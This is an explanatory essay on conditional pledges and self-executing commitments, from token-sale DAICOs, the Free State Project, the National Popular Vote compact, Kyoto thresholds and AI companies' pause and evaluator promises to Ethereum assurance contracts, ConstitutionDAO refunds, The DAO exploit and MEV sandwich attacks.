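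In January 2018, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed letting token holders vote on how a project receives the money it has raised. His proposal, called a DAICO, was meant for token sales, in which a project raises money by selling digital tokens that buyers may later use or resell. Sellers typically got all the money at the start. In a DAICO, a smart contract holds the money and lets the developers withdraw it at a set rate, called the "tap". Token holders can vote to raise the rate or to shut the project down. If they shut it down, the contract returns the remaining money to them in proportion to their tokens.

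Suppose a project sells 1,200 tokens at 1 each and sets the tap so that the developers can withdraw 50 a month. If the holders end the project after six months, the developers have received 300 and the holders get back 0.75 per token. Most backers of failed Kickstarter projects have recovered much less. The holders can get this refund whether the developers are dishonest or merely incompetent.

The tap, though, releases money over time whether or not the developers make progress. If nobody votes, developers who do nothing receive the full amount after two years. The threat also weakens as the money runs out. By the start of the last month, only 50 is left to withhold, even if most of the work still has to be done. Strausz's scheme avoids this by holding back a large payment until the end.

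At least one project, a games platform called The Abyss, sold tokens under such an arrangement in 2018. One sale is little evidence of how well the votes protect buyers, and the result would be hard to compare with Kickstarter's delivery rate. Kickstarter backers want the product, but token buyers can profit by selling their tokens before the product exists, so some may not mind whether the developers ever deliver.

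Resale also changes who votes. If the price of a token in the example falls to 0.50 after six months, a newcomer can buy tokens at that price and vote to shut the project down for a refund of 0.75. She would gain from closing it even if the original buyers still wanted the developers to finish.

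## Are conditional pledges to act kept when nobody holds a deposit?

An organiser can put money in escrow, but not a house move, a state's electoral votes or a company's restraint. Those who pledge such things have to act later, when they may have changed their minds. The table compares five pledges of this kind.

| | What they pledged | What triggers it | Who checks | What a defaulter loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
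| Free State Project | To move to New Hampshire within five years | 20,000 signatures | Nobody, since movers report themselves | Nothing |
| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact | To give a state's electoral votes to the winner of the national vote | Members holding 270 electoral votes | Anyone can read the laws, and courts settle disputes | Possibly a lawsuit |
| Kyoto Protocol | To limit greenhouse gas emissions | 55 countries, including enough large emitters | Reviewers under the treaty | A tighter target later, unless it leaves |
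| Anthropic's pause policy since February 2026 | To pause AI development if safeguards are inadequate | A significant lead over competitors | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | To give outsiders the access that employees have | No condition on rivals | The evaluators | Reputation |

### Moving to New Hampshire

Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, founded the Free State Project in 2001 to gather libertarians in one small state. Signers declared that they would move within five years of the 20,000th signature. According to Reason magazine, this condition was meant to keep people from moving and finding they had come nearly alone. Sorens told The Dartmouth (*Free State Project reaches goal*, 2016) that the project chose New Hampshire from ten states after it had 5,000 signatures, so the earliest signers promised to move before they knew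 which state it would be.

The Free State Project (2016) announced on 3 February that it had reached 20,000 signatures and that almost 2,000 people had already moved. Its president said that signers now had five years to move, according to Motherboard. Reason wrote that the idea had worked, although the condition had only just been met.

The best available count of movers is about 6,232, or 31% of 20,000, as of May 2022, 15 months after the deadline. But 1,909 of them moved before the project reached its target, leaving about 4,300 who moved afterwards. If all of those were among the roughly 18,000 signers who still owed a move, 24% of that group kept their promise. The true share could be lower, because the count may include people who joined after 2016, or higher, if some signers moved without telling the project. On any of these figures, signers defaulted far more often than Kickstarter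 creators do.

One likely reason is that the signatures took so long to collect. The project still had only 8,000 in 2008, and many signers had years to marry, buy a house or lose interest before anyone asked them to move. The backers of the RoboCop statue had to stand by their pledges for 45 days at most. The project could have let signatures expire after a few years, but reaching 20,000 would then have taken even longer.

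The project also recruited people who agreed to move however many others signed the main pledge. When just over 7,500 people had signed that pledge, Reason's *Free State Update* reported that 1,000 people had agreed to move within two years. Sorens credits the early movers with bringing in many later signers, because the project could advertise what the movers had begun to achieve. A player who commits unconditionally in the public goods game only gives the others a chance to free-ride, but early movers in New Hampshire also showed people who were unsure about the plan that it could work.

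The project survived the defaults because a few thousand movers can do part of what 20,000 could. A plan that needed all 20,000 would have failed. In 2017, Free Staters held 17 of the 400 seats in the state's House of Representatives.

A deposit might have helped. If each signer had paid $500, refundable on proof of a New Hampshire address, fewer people would have signed, but their number would have better predicted how many would move. Someone would have had to hold the earliest deposits for up to about 19 years, from the first signatures to the 2021 deadline for moving.

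PledgeBank, a website that the British group mySociety launched in 2005, hosted conditional promises of all kinds. Users wrote pledges of the form "I will do this, but only if this many other people do too", and the site notified signers when enough people had joined. It held no money and relied on signers to keep their word. Nobody seems to have published figures on what share of them did.

PledgeBank's best-known pledge shows why it would be hard to measure how often people keep their pledges. More than 10,000 people promised to refuse to register for a British identity card and to give £10 to a legal defence fund. Parliament abolished the scheme in 2010, before most of them had to decide whether to refuse.

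### A law that waits for other laws

American states appoint 538 electors, and a candidate who wins 270 of them becomes president. Nearly every state gives all its electors to whoever wins that state, so a candidate can win with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. States that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to give their electors to the winner of the national vote instead, once the member states together have 270.

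The condition matters because a state that did this alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, without ensuring that the winner of the national popular vote became president. A commitment of 270 electoral votes guarantees that result.

The compact resembles Tennenholtz's program equilibrium more closely than a crowdfunding pledge does. Whether each state's law takes effect depends on the contents of other states' laws, which anyone can read. According to the text published by National Popular Vote, the group campaigning for the compact, states must enact it "in substantially the same form", which usefully allows for small differences in wording. For example, the model text has "shall take effect" where the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* have "takes effect", a difference that would make two of Tennenholtz's programs defect against each other.

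Virginia joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in April 2026, bringing the total to 222 electoral votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). After the November elections, NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) listed five more states that could join, all of which will have Democratic-controlled governments in 2027: Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6).

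The compact needs 48 more votes, and these five states have 61. Their total falls to 42 without Pennsylvania and to 46 without Michigan, so either state can block the plan unless a state outside the five joins. If both join, any two of the other three would be enough.

All five states are battlegrounds, where candidates spend much of their time and money, so the states that could complete the compact have the most to lose from it. NPR reports that governors or incoming governors in Pennsylvania and Nevada are open to signing. Arizona's governor, who used to support the compact, has not commented recently.

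No member of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has yet had to act on its pledge, because the compact takes effect only when members hold 270 electoral votes. Opponents had introduced repeal bills in six member states by October 2019, none of them successful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*. In 2020, 52% of Colorado voters chose to stay in the compact. But membership currently requires almost nothing of a state, so this record is little help in predicting what members would do after a result their own voters opposed. The advocacy group National Popular Vote gives the example of 2004, when the compact would have awarded California's 55 electors to George W. Bush, although 55% of the state's voters had chosen John Kerry.

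### Can a state leave after seeing the result?

A member can withdraw from the compact at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office. In practice, this binds members from 20 July of an election year until the inauguration in January, though a state that disliked the opinion polls could still leave by 19 July.

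Leaving could also end the compact for everyone. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona and Nevada joined, the members would have 273 votes, and the departure of any state with more than three would take them below 270. (The 2030 census could do the same without anyone leaving, because it will redistribute electoral votes among the states.)

John Samples of the Cato Institute has suggested that a state could withdraw from the National Popular Vote compact once it knew who had won the election. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* gives two main legal reasons why it could not. A 2022 federal law requires states to appoint electors on election day, under laws enacted before that day. The Constitution also forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and courts treat interstate compacts as contracts.

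The federal law is the stronger protection, because it applies whether or not the compact is a binding contract. But it would not stop a state from repealing its membership between 20 July and election day. The other members would have to rely on the contract for that.

Among the decisions National Popular Vote cites for its argument that the presidential compact is a contract is a 2012 ruling by a California appeal court, which struck down a state law that overrode part of a tax compact. The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2015 and held that the tax compact did not bind the state. The presidential compact has a better claim to be a contract, since it takes effect only if other states act and it restricts withdrawal, but no court has ruled on it.

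The members may also need the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for agreements between states. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics think the compact needs consent because it would change key parts of presidential elections, while its sponsors reply that the Constitution leaves the appointment of electors to the states. If the critics won in court after a close election, members might be free to appoint electors as they did before the compact.

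Members would also depend on vote counts from states that have not joined. Norman Miller, a law professor at Willamette University, told NPR that relying on 51 separate election administrations would "sow discord and distrust". John Koza, who chairs National Popular Vote, answered that each state already certifies its count and that officials only have to add up the counts.

### Treaties that need a minimum number of members

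Many treaties take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. To see why, suppose each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 30. If nine cut, each of them gains 26 and the one that stays out gains 36.

Without a threshold, countries therefore leave until only three are still cutting. Those three gain 2 each, and if one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of 30.

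But the threat is hard to believe. If one country refused, the other nine could sign a new treaty without it and gain 26 each instead of nothing. A threshold can be credible only if the countries would find it difficult to negotiate again.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model countries that choose the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. They predict that the threshold sustains a treaty that only some countries sign. They also explain why countries that don't intend to sign may vote for a high threshold. In the example, an outsider gains 36 when nine countries cut but only 12 when three do.

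The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36% of those emissions, refused to ratify in 2001. Russia had about 17%, and the remaining industrialised countries together had only 47%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February.

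The threshold brought the Kyoto Protocol into force but did not ensure that members met their targets. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw and left before the penalty could apply.

### What AI companies have promised about one another

AI companies face a version of the same problem. A company that slows down to work on safety may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of disaster.

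Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In an earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

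This rule makes a pause depend on how capable rivals' models are, not on whether rivals pause too. Suppose two companies both adopt it. If they are level, neither pauses, but if one is far ahead, it may pause until the other gets closer. They can't both be ahead, so the rule can never require both to pause. If each had instead promised to pause when the other did, both could pause, but they would also be keeping their promises if neither did.

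The size of a lead is also hard to check. Companies have unreleased models, so outsiders might misjudge who is ahead, and Anthropic can't be sure about its competitors either. The company that decides whether the condition holds also stands to lose from pausing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

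Anthropic promised to take only one of its three proposed steps by itself, the one on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company is reported to have made its promise conditional on the other's. If one backed out, the other would have no agreed reason to follow.

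The promises to admit evaluators are therefore unconditional, while the slowdown depends on others. Amodei said that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so it also depends on companies that have promised nothing.

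The companies would also have to agree on what slowing down means. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his reply nor Altman's endorses the whole plan. A company that kept training but delayed its releases would keep the promise as Musk describes it but break Amodei's version, which concerns how fast the models improve.

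Evaluators could help with this if the companies did reach an agreement. They would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow, and report incidents. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with evaluators. A rival's pledge to limit training is more credible if someone inside the company can see its training runs, much as a program in Tennenholtz's model can cooperate safely because it can read the other program. However, a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily may also be able to remove them, perhaps just when they find something.

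Without a contract or a law, the main penalty for a broken promise is damage to a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei discussed principles for AI legislation and what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice that had little to do with their decision. If rivals noticed this, they would have less reason to fear losing staff over a broken promise.

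## How do smart contracts carry out group pledges, and how have they performed?

When people pledge money, a smart contract can hold it and pay it out under rules that contributors can read in advance.

### An assurance contract on Ethereum

Suppose the organiser of the road needs 90 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, by 30 June. He writes a short program containing these figures and publishes it on the blockchain, where it has its own address. Villagers can read the program before they send money to it. In simplified form, it looks like this:

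```
goal = 90,  deadline = 30 June,  total = 0

deposit(amount)   works before the deadline
    add amount to the sender's balance
    add amount to total

release()         works once, after the deadline, if total >= goal
    send total to the organiser

refund()          works after the deadline, if total < goal
    amount = the sender's balance
    set the sender's balance to 0
    send amount to the sender
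```

A villager who deposits 9 in May can't take it back before the deadline, because the program has no instruction for that. The organiser can't withdraw the money before then either. After 30 June, he receives everything if the total is 90 or more. If it is only 81, each of the nine villagers who paid can collect her 9.

The program runs only when someone sends it a request, and the sender pays a fee, called gas, to the operators of the network. A villager who wants her refund therefore has to request it and pay the fee.

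Adding a refund bonus takes little extra code. The organiser would deposit 18 when he publishes the contract, enough to pay a bonus of 2 to as many as nine villagers. Each refund would be 11 instead of 9, and he could no longer keep the bonuses if the campaign failed.

### The older Bitcoin method

In Bitcoin, contributors can make the same kind of pledge without handing over any money in advance. Hearn, in *Contract*, explains how. A Bitcoin transaction has inputs, which are the coins it spends, and outputs, which are the payments it makes. The network rejects any transaction whose outputs exceed its inputs. A signature normally covers the whole transaction, but a signer can choose one that covers the outputs and only her own input. The campaign then works as follows:

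1. The organiser announces an address and a target, such as 1,000 bitcoins.
2. Each contributor writes a transaction that pays 1,000 bitcoins to that address but has only her own coins, perhaps 10, as its input. She signs it and sends it to the organiser's server. On its own, it is invalid.
3. When the pledges add up to 1,000, the server merges the inputs into one transaction. The signatures are still valid because the output has not changed.
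4. The organiser sends the merged transaction to the network, and everyone pays at once.

The coins stay in the contributors' own wallets until the last step, so a failed campaign has nothing to refund. A contributor can cancel her pledge by spending the coins on something else, which invalidates her input. This makes her pledge about as binding as a Kickstarter pledge before the campaign closes, and less binding than a deposit on Ethereum.

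An organiser with 900 bitcoins in pledges towards a target of 1,000 can add the last 100 himself, and the merged transaction pays them straight back to him. He could do much the same on Ethereum by depositing from a second account. Both systems ensure that the organiser receives the full target, but not that all of it came from other people.

### Deposits with reaction functions

Gudmundsson and Hougaard outline how smart contracts could carry out more complex promises. Each player publishes a contract containing her reaction function and deposits the most she is willing to contribute. A coordinating contract collects the functions and deposits, computes a fixed point, pays the resulting contributions and returns the rest.

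Suppose four players each have 20 points and promise to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Three deposit all 20, but the fourth deposits 12. The coordinating contract starts with these amounts and applies the rules repeatedly.

| Round | Each of the three | The fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 12 |
| 1 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |

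The contract then pays 48 points into the project and returns 8 to each of the three who deposited more. The smallest deposit limits everyone's contribution, even though all four promised to match the others.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard expect finding a fixed point to be the main practical difficulty, although repeated arithmetic is enough for rules like this one. No search is needed if the players form a chain in which each reacts only to those before her. For example, if Anna commits 16 points, Ben commits to match Anna, and Carol commits to give half of what Ben gives, the contributions are 16, 16 and 8. But Anna's contribution is then unconditional, so she has no protection if the others promise little.

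The design is only a sketch, and no group seems to have used it with real money.

### Lighthouse and Flipstarter

Hearn built an app called Lighthouse for the Bitcoin method and released it in January 2015. According to CoinDesk's *Lighthouse Raises Charity Crowdfunding Target in 24 Hours* (2015), a demonstration campaign for the charity Medic Mobile quickly raised its target of 3.5 bitcoins. Bitsquare, a project to build a decentralised bitcoin exchange, raised only about 54 of the 120 bitcoins it wanted, from 55 supporters in 20 days. Hearn said users had created dozens of projects in the first two weeks, but nobody seems to have published an overall success rate.

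Changes in the price of bitcoin made long campaigns risky, because a target set in bitcoin might no longer cover a project's costs by the time it was met. Hearn's company tried asking people to pledge in dollars first and planned to start the bitcoin campaign only when enough of them had shown interest.

Flipstarter used the same method on Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin in 2017. *Flipstarters on Bitcoin Cash* counts 134 funded projects that raised 15,545.84 coins between them, an average of 116. The count covers only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate. It may also be incomplete, since anyone could run a campaign on their own server and a volunteer had to find the campaigns by searching forums and social media, as he explained in *Anyone want to help keep flipstarter listing updated?*

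The funded projects included Bitcoin Cash Node, whose developers raised their full target of 978 coins in 2020 to work on the currency's software. A campaign by Bitcoin ABC, a rival team, expired without reaching its target.

### ConstitutionDAO's refunds

In November 2021, a group called ConstitutionDAO raised about $47 million in ether from 17,437 accounts to bid for a copy of the US Constitution at Sotheby's. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages shared money through smart contracts.) The group lost the auction, and it had promised refunds if that happened.

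That promise was not in the code. Matthew and Brileigh explain in *How ConstitutionDAO was configured on Juicebox* that the funding platform, Juicebox, allowed refunds only of money above a project's target. ConstitutionDAO had set no target, so none of the money was refundable. The organisers could also change the rules at any time without notice. As a safeguard, they had appointed 13 keyholders, including well-known people in the field, and required nine of them to approve any action.

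After the auction, the organisers kept their word by setting the target to zero, which made all the money refundable. They then permanently gave up control of the project. Contributors had reclaimed nearly half of the money by 23 November, according to CoinDesk's *ConstitutionDAO to Shut Down, Nearly 50% of Funds Already Returned* (2021).

Fees consumed much of the smaller refunds. The Defiant reported that the median contribution was $206.26, and that contributing cost about $60 and claiming a refund probably cost another $60. The fees did not depend on the amount, so they were only a small share of large contributions.

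| Contribution | Fees to pay in and claim back | Fees as a share of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $206 (the median) | $120 | 58% |
| $1,000 | $120 | 12% |
| $10,000 | $120 | 1.2% |

Some people faced higher fees, including one contributor who would have had to pay $168 to recover $400, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Getting a Crypto Refund Can Be Very Expensive*. Blockworks' *ConstitutionDAO Will Shut Down After Raising $49M* put the total fees for contributing at $866,918, or about $50 per contributor, and warned that some small contributions might be worth less than the fees. Quartz expected the combined fees for contributions and refunds to exceed $1.5 million. That is only about 3% of the money raised, but the median contributor stood to lose more than half of their contribution.

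With fees like these, a refund bonus would have had to exceed 58% of the median contribution just to cover the contributor's costs. Fees vary greatly between blockchains, and on Bitcoin Cash contributors to Flipstarter campaigns paid almost nothing, according to The Bitcoin Cash Podcast's *What is Flipstarter and why is it exciting?*

### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The DAO, an earlier group on Ethereum, was a venture fund whose members would decide together what to invest in. In 2016, it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, but lost about a third of it because of an error in its contract.

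Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares the error to a cash machine that pays out money before it deducts the amount from the customer's account. Swapping the last two lines of the refund instruction in the pseudocode above would create this error. Suppose the campaign has failed with 81 in the contract, of which 9 belongs to an attacker. She claims her refund through her own contract, which automatically claims again whenever it receives money. Each payment of 9 triggers another claim before the road contract has set her balance to zero, so after nine claims she has all 81.

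Three weeks before the attack, Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues had published a warning about The DAO's flaws. On 17 June, the attacker began moving out 3.6 million ether, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. A group of friendly hackers tried to recover money by exploiting The DAO themselves, but Fortune (2016) reported that they only partly succeeded.

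The remaining option was to change the ledger. Opponents objected that this would undermine the claim that nobody could tamper with a blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said that no single body, itself included, could make the decision (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). On 20 July, new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's members could withdraw it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners, who ran the computers that maintained the ledger, were using the new version. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) explains that the change altered only balances, not Ethereum's rules.

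Some people continued to use the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the money. The total value of its currency is less than 1% of that of Ethereum's.

The outcome of a smart contract is therefore final only if most of the network's users and operators accept it. A small campaign can't count on a similar rescue. The DAO's attacker had taken about 5% of all ether in existence, which gave almost everyone on the network a reason to act. The DAO's slow withdrawal procedure, which Sirer had criticised, probably also gave them time to agree before the attacker could spend the money.

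In 2026, about 75,000 ether from the rescue, worth more than $220 million, remained unclaimed, according to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*. The people managing this ether plan to invest most of it and spend the returns on making Ethereum safer, while still honouring members' claims.

### What a contract can verify

The road contract depends only on who has paid and whether the deadline has passed, both of which the blockchain records. The contract cannot check whether the organiser has built the road. In *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, Gans (2019) argues that blockchains can reduce the cost of finding out whether someone has kept a promise but don't inherently reduce the cost of proving it to an outsider.

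Suppose two firms promise each other services that cost each firm 45 to provide and are worth 150 in total, for a combined gain of 60. A firm that defaults and is challenged must pay the other 70, while an honest firm that is challenged spends 10 on proof. A challenge therefore costs a defaulter 60 more than an honest firm. Since defaulting saves 45, each firm has to challenge the other at least three quarters of the time to deter default.

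If a check costs 50, checking at that rate costs the two firms 75 in total, more than they gain from the deal. A blockchain that cut the cost of a check to 10 would reduce the total to 15. But if proof costs 30, a challenge costs a defaulter only 40 more than it costs an honest firm, so defaulting is profitable even if the other firm always checks.

Gans also points out that the right person must hold the evidence. If the villagers' money stays in escrow until they confirm that the road is finished, they can use the road without confirming it, and the organiser won't be paid. The contract would work better if the organiser could prove that he had finished, or if it paid him unless the villagers could prove that he hadn't.

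Deposits can sometimes replace proof by making honesty the best choice for both parties. In an example by Gans, a buyer pays $15 for a product worth $30 to him and must say whether the seller sent the right one. If he falsely complains, the seller can challenge him. The buyer then pays a $6 fine and chooses between keeping the product for $10 and returning it for $6 in compensation. He keeps it, because it is worth $30 to him, and pays $16 in total instead of $15. If the product is worthless, he returns it, and the seller pays a larger fine for having challenged him.

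This is hard to apply to a public good, because villagers can't return a road and may disagree about whether it is good enough. Even for ordinary sales, Gans leaves open whether people would understand such arrangements and find them practical.

### Oracles, deposits and administrators

A contract that depends on facts outside the blockchain needs an oracle to supply them. Hearn's example is a man who wants his grandson to inherit his bitcoins when he dies. Spending the coins requires signatures from both the grandson and an oracle, and the oracle signs only after confirming the death. Hearn suggests requiring signatures from most of a group of independent oracles, so that nobody has to trust any single one. ConstitutionDAO could have promised refunds in its code if it had arranged for an oracle to report who won the auction.

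Bitcoin Wiki's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* proposes using human judges in a similar way. The organiser would owe contributors a bonus if the campaign failed, or if it succeeded but he did not deliver the good to the satisfaction of two out of three arbitrators. This would discourage him from setting an easy target and then failing to build anything. The scheme needed features that Bitcoin didn't have when its author proposed it.

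A smart contract can also enforce a promise only up to the amount deposited. If someone pledged to move to New Hampshire and didn't, the contract could keep her deposit but couldn't make her move. Larger deposits tie up more money that people might need for other things. In Gans's example, a $15 sale requires $21 in escrow.

The risk to contributors also depends on who can change the contract. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that nobody can change a contract after it is published, but ConstitutionDAO's organisers could change their project's settings at any time. Juicebox also let organisers choose a three-day delay before any change took effect. A delay warns contributors, but it doesn't help them much if they can't withdraw their money in the meantime. Making a contract impossible to change also carries a risk, because nobody can then fix mistakes in it.

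### Conditions beyond a total

Few contracts that groups have used seem to depend on anything more complicated than the total pledged. Lighthouse and Flipstarter checked only whether pledges had reached the target. ConstitutionDAO's contract had no such check, and The DAO's members were supposed to decide by voting. None of the four let contributors make pledges that varied with how much each of the others gave.

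Group funding on blockchains has continued with newer tools. Bitcoin Cash users have had the site FundMe.cash since mid-2024, and the Bitcoin Cash Podcast used it for its ninth funding round after using Flipstarter for earlier ones (Jeremy, in *Fundme 9 Record*). The revived DAO plans to let Ethereum users vote on how to distribute its money, but voting doesn't let them make their own contributions depend on what others give.

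People sometimes want to make more complex promises. During Bitcoin Cash Node's campaign, someone offered to add one coin to his own pledge for every new contributor. The project's list of contributors includes a person who gave 1.70 coins and cited this offer as the reason. Flipstarter pledges were for fixed amounts, so the offer was not part of the contract, and the new contributor had to trust the person who made it to add the coin.

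## How can self-executing commitments be exploited?

Most theory of conditional commitments assumes that all players commit at the same time and that a neutral party then works out the result. Gudmundsson and Hougaard, for example, have a coordinating contract collect every reaction function before computing a fixed point. On a real blockchain, people can publish contracts at any time, and the operators who process them may have their own money at stake.

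### Committing first

The two neighbours in the earlier example want a streetlight that costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of them. If they split the cost evenly, each gains 10. But suppose one of them, Anna, moves first and publishes a contract that pays 41 if Ben pays at least 59, and nothing otherwise. Ben gets a refund if the light isn't built.

| Ben pays | Anna's contract pays | Anna gains | Ben gains |
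|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 41 | 19 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's best choice is to pay 59. Without the contract, he could have offered 50 and expected Anna to add the rest, because she would rather gain 10 than have no light. The contract prevents her from adding the rest, so Ben has to believe her threat.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat a contract as a way for a player to rule out some of her own later moves. They point out that deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. If only one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits before the other chooses. If both have one, the first contract can also respond to the second. Ben gains nothing by deploying a contract that caps his payment at 50, because Anna's contract still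 won't pay.

Anna could even demand that Ben deploy a particular contract. Her contract could check that his matched the exact text she specified, without analyzing what it would do. Tennenholtz's programs use the same comparison to sustain cooperation.

Players may also be unable to work out where a set of contracts will lead. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two contracts in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move. They prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method stays practical as the game grows.

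In practice, Anna's threat is weaker than in the model. Her contract controls only the money she puts into it, so if Ben held out, she could add 9 from another account. A smart contract can more easily guarantee that you will pay than that you won't.

### Games that resist early commitment

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call a game Stackelberg resilient if contracts leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, regardless of the order in which players deploy them. They tested two escrow designs that serve the same purpose and found that only one was resilient.

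In the vulnerable design, a seller publishes a digital fingerprint of a file, and both sides leave a deposit. If the buyer complains, the contract checks the file she received against the fingerprint. Suppose the file is worth 30 to the buyer, the price is 15 and the deposit is 10, so an honest sale leaves her 15 better off. The seller can commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to making a false complaint. If she agrees, she receives the right file but loses her deposit, which leaves her 5 better off. If she refuses, she receives the wrong file and gets her money back, so she gains nothing.

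The seller gains nothing from this either, so the attack works only if he is willing to hurt the buyer when he loses nothing by it. The buyer must also be able to bind herself by deploying a contract. If she couldn't, she would wait for the file and accept it.

The resilient design sends disputes to an oracle, and both sides must put down deposits to contest a dispute. Because the oracle sometimes makes mistakes, a seller who provokes a false complaint might lose the dispute.

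Landis and Schwartzbach prove that letting more people deploy contracts doesn't make a vulnerable game safe. In one of their examples, a third player can defuse a threat by committing before the person who makes it. Committing last doesn't work, because the others know she will then choose what suits her best.

### When the processor has a stake

Whoever assembles a block of transactions decides which ones to include and in what order. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026) defines maximal extractable value (MEV) as the most profit that person could make from these choices.

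Group pledges give the operator who processes them several ways to profit. In the five-player game described earlier, suppose four players have each promised to contribute if at least four people do. If the fifth player is the operator, he can read their promises first, refuse to contribute and earn 2.6 instead of 2. An operator can also profit from a campaign that pays a refund bonus if it fails. If he has pledged and produces the last block before the deadline, he can leave out the final pledge needed to reach the goal and collect the bonus.

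The best-documented abuse is the sandwich attack on traders. Suppose an automated exchange holds 100 ether and 100,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A trader who spends 10 ether should get 9,091 tokens. A bot detects the pending order and gets its own order, to buy tokens with 5 ether, processed first. This raises the price, so the trader gets only 8,282 tokens. The bot then sells its tokens for 5.97 ether, a profit of 0.97 ether before fees.

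*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted sandwich attacks made between July 2023 and June 2026 on transactions that were supposed to be protected from them.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum (private transactions only) | 30,607 | $255,000 |
| Base | 1,889 | $2,400 |
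| Arbitrum and Monad | none found | – |

The Solana attacks earned only about $12 each on average. Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate of $233.8 million from another kind of MEV, a form of arbitrage between exchanges, in the 19 months to March 2025. They warn that such figures are lower bounds.

### Hiding transactions or policing the processor

Traders can hide their orders from bots by using private channels, but they then have to trust the people who run the channels and the software that connects to them. In March 2024, the company Jito closed a service that had let bots see some pending Solana transactions. Solana's backers later withdrew support from validators, the operators who produce blocks, that seemed to be helping attackers. The share of attacks that occurred in blocks from validators with unusually high attack rates fell from 50% to 2%. But the total number of attacks rose from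 9,000 a day in the first period that Heimbach and colleagues studied to about 20,000 a day in the last. By then, the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps, although the researchers couldn't establish that the apps were leaking orders.

Encryption can hide a transaction until its place in the order is fixed. According to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this adds delay and requires further security assumptions. It also can't protect a transaction that leaks before the user encrypts it.

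Another option is to process commitments on secure hardware, which can prove to outsiders what program it is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how this would let a party commit to forgetting what it has seen. A mediator could then read everyone's pledges, carry them out and delete them. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

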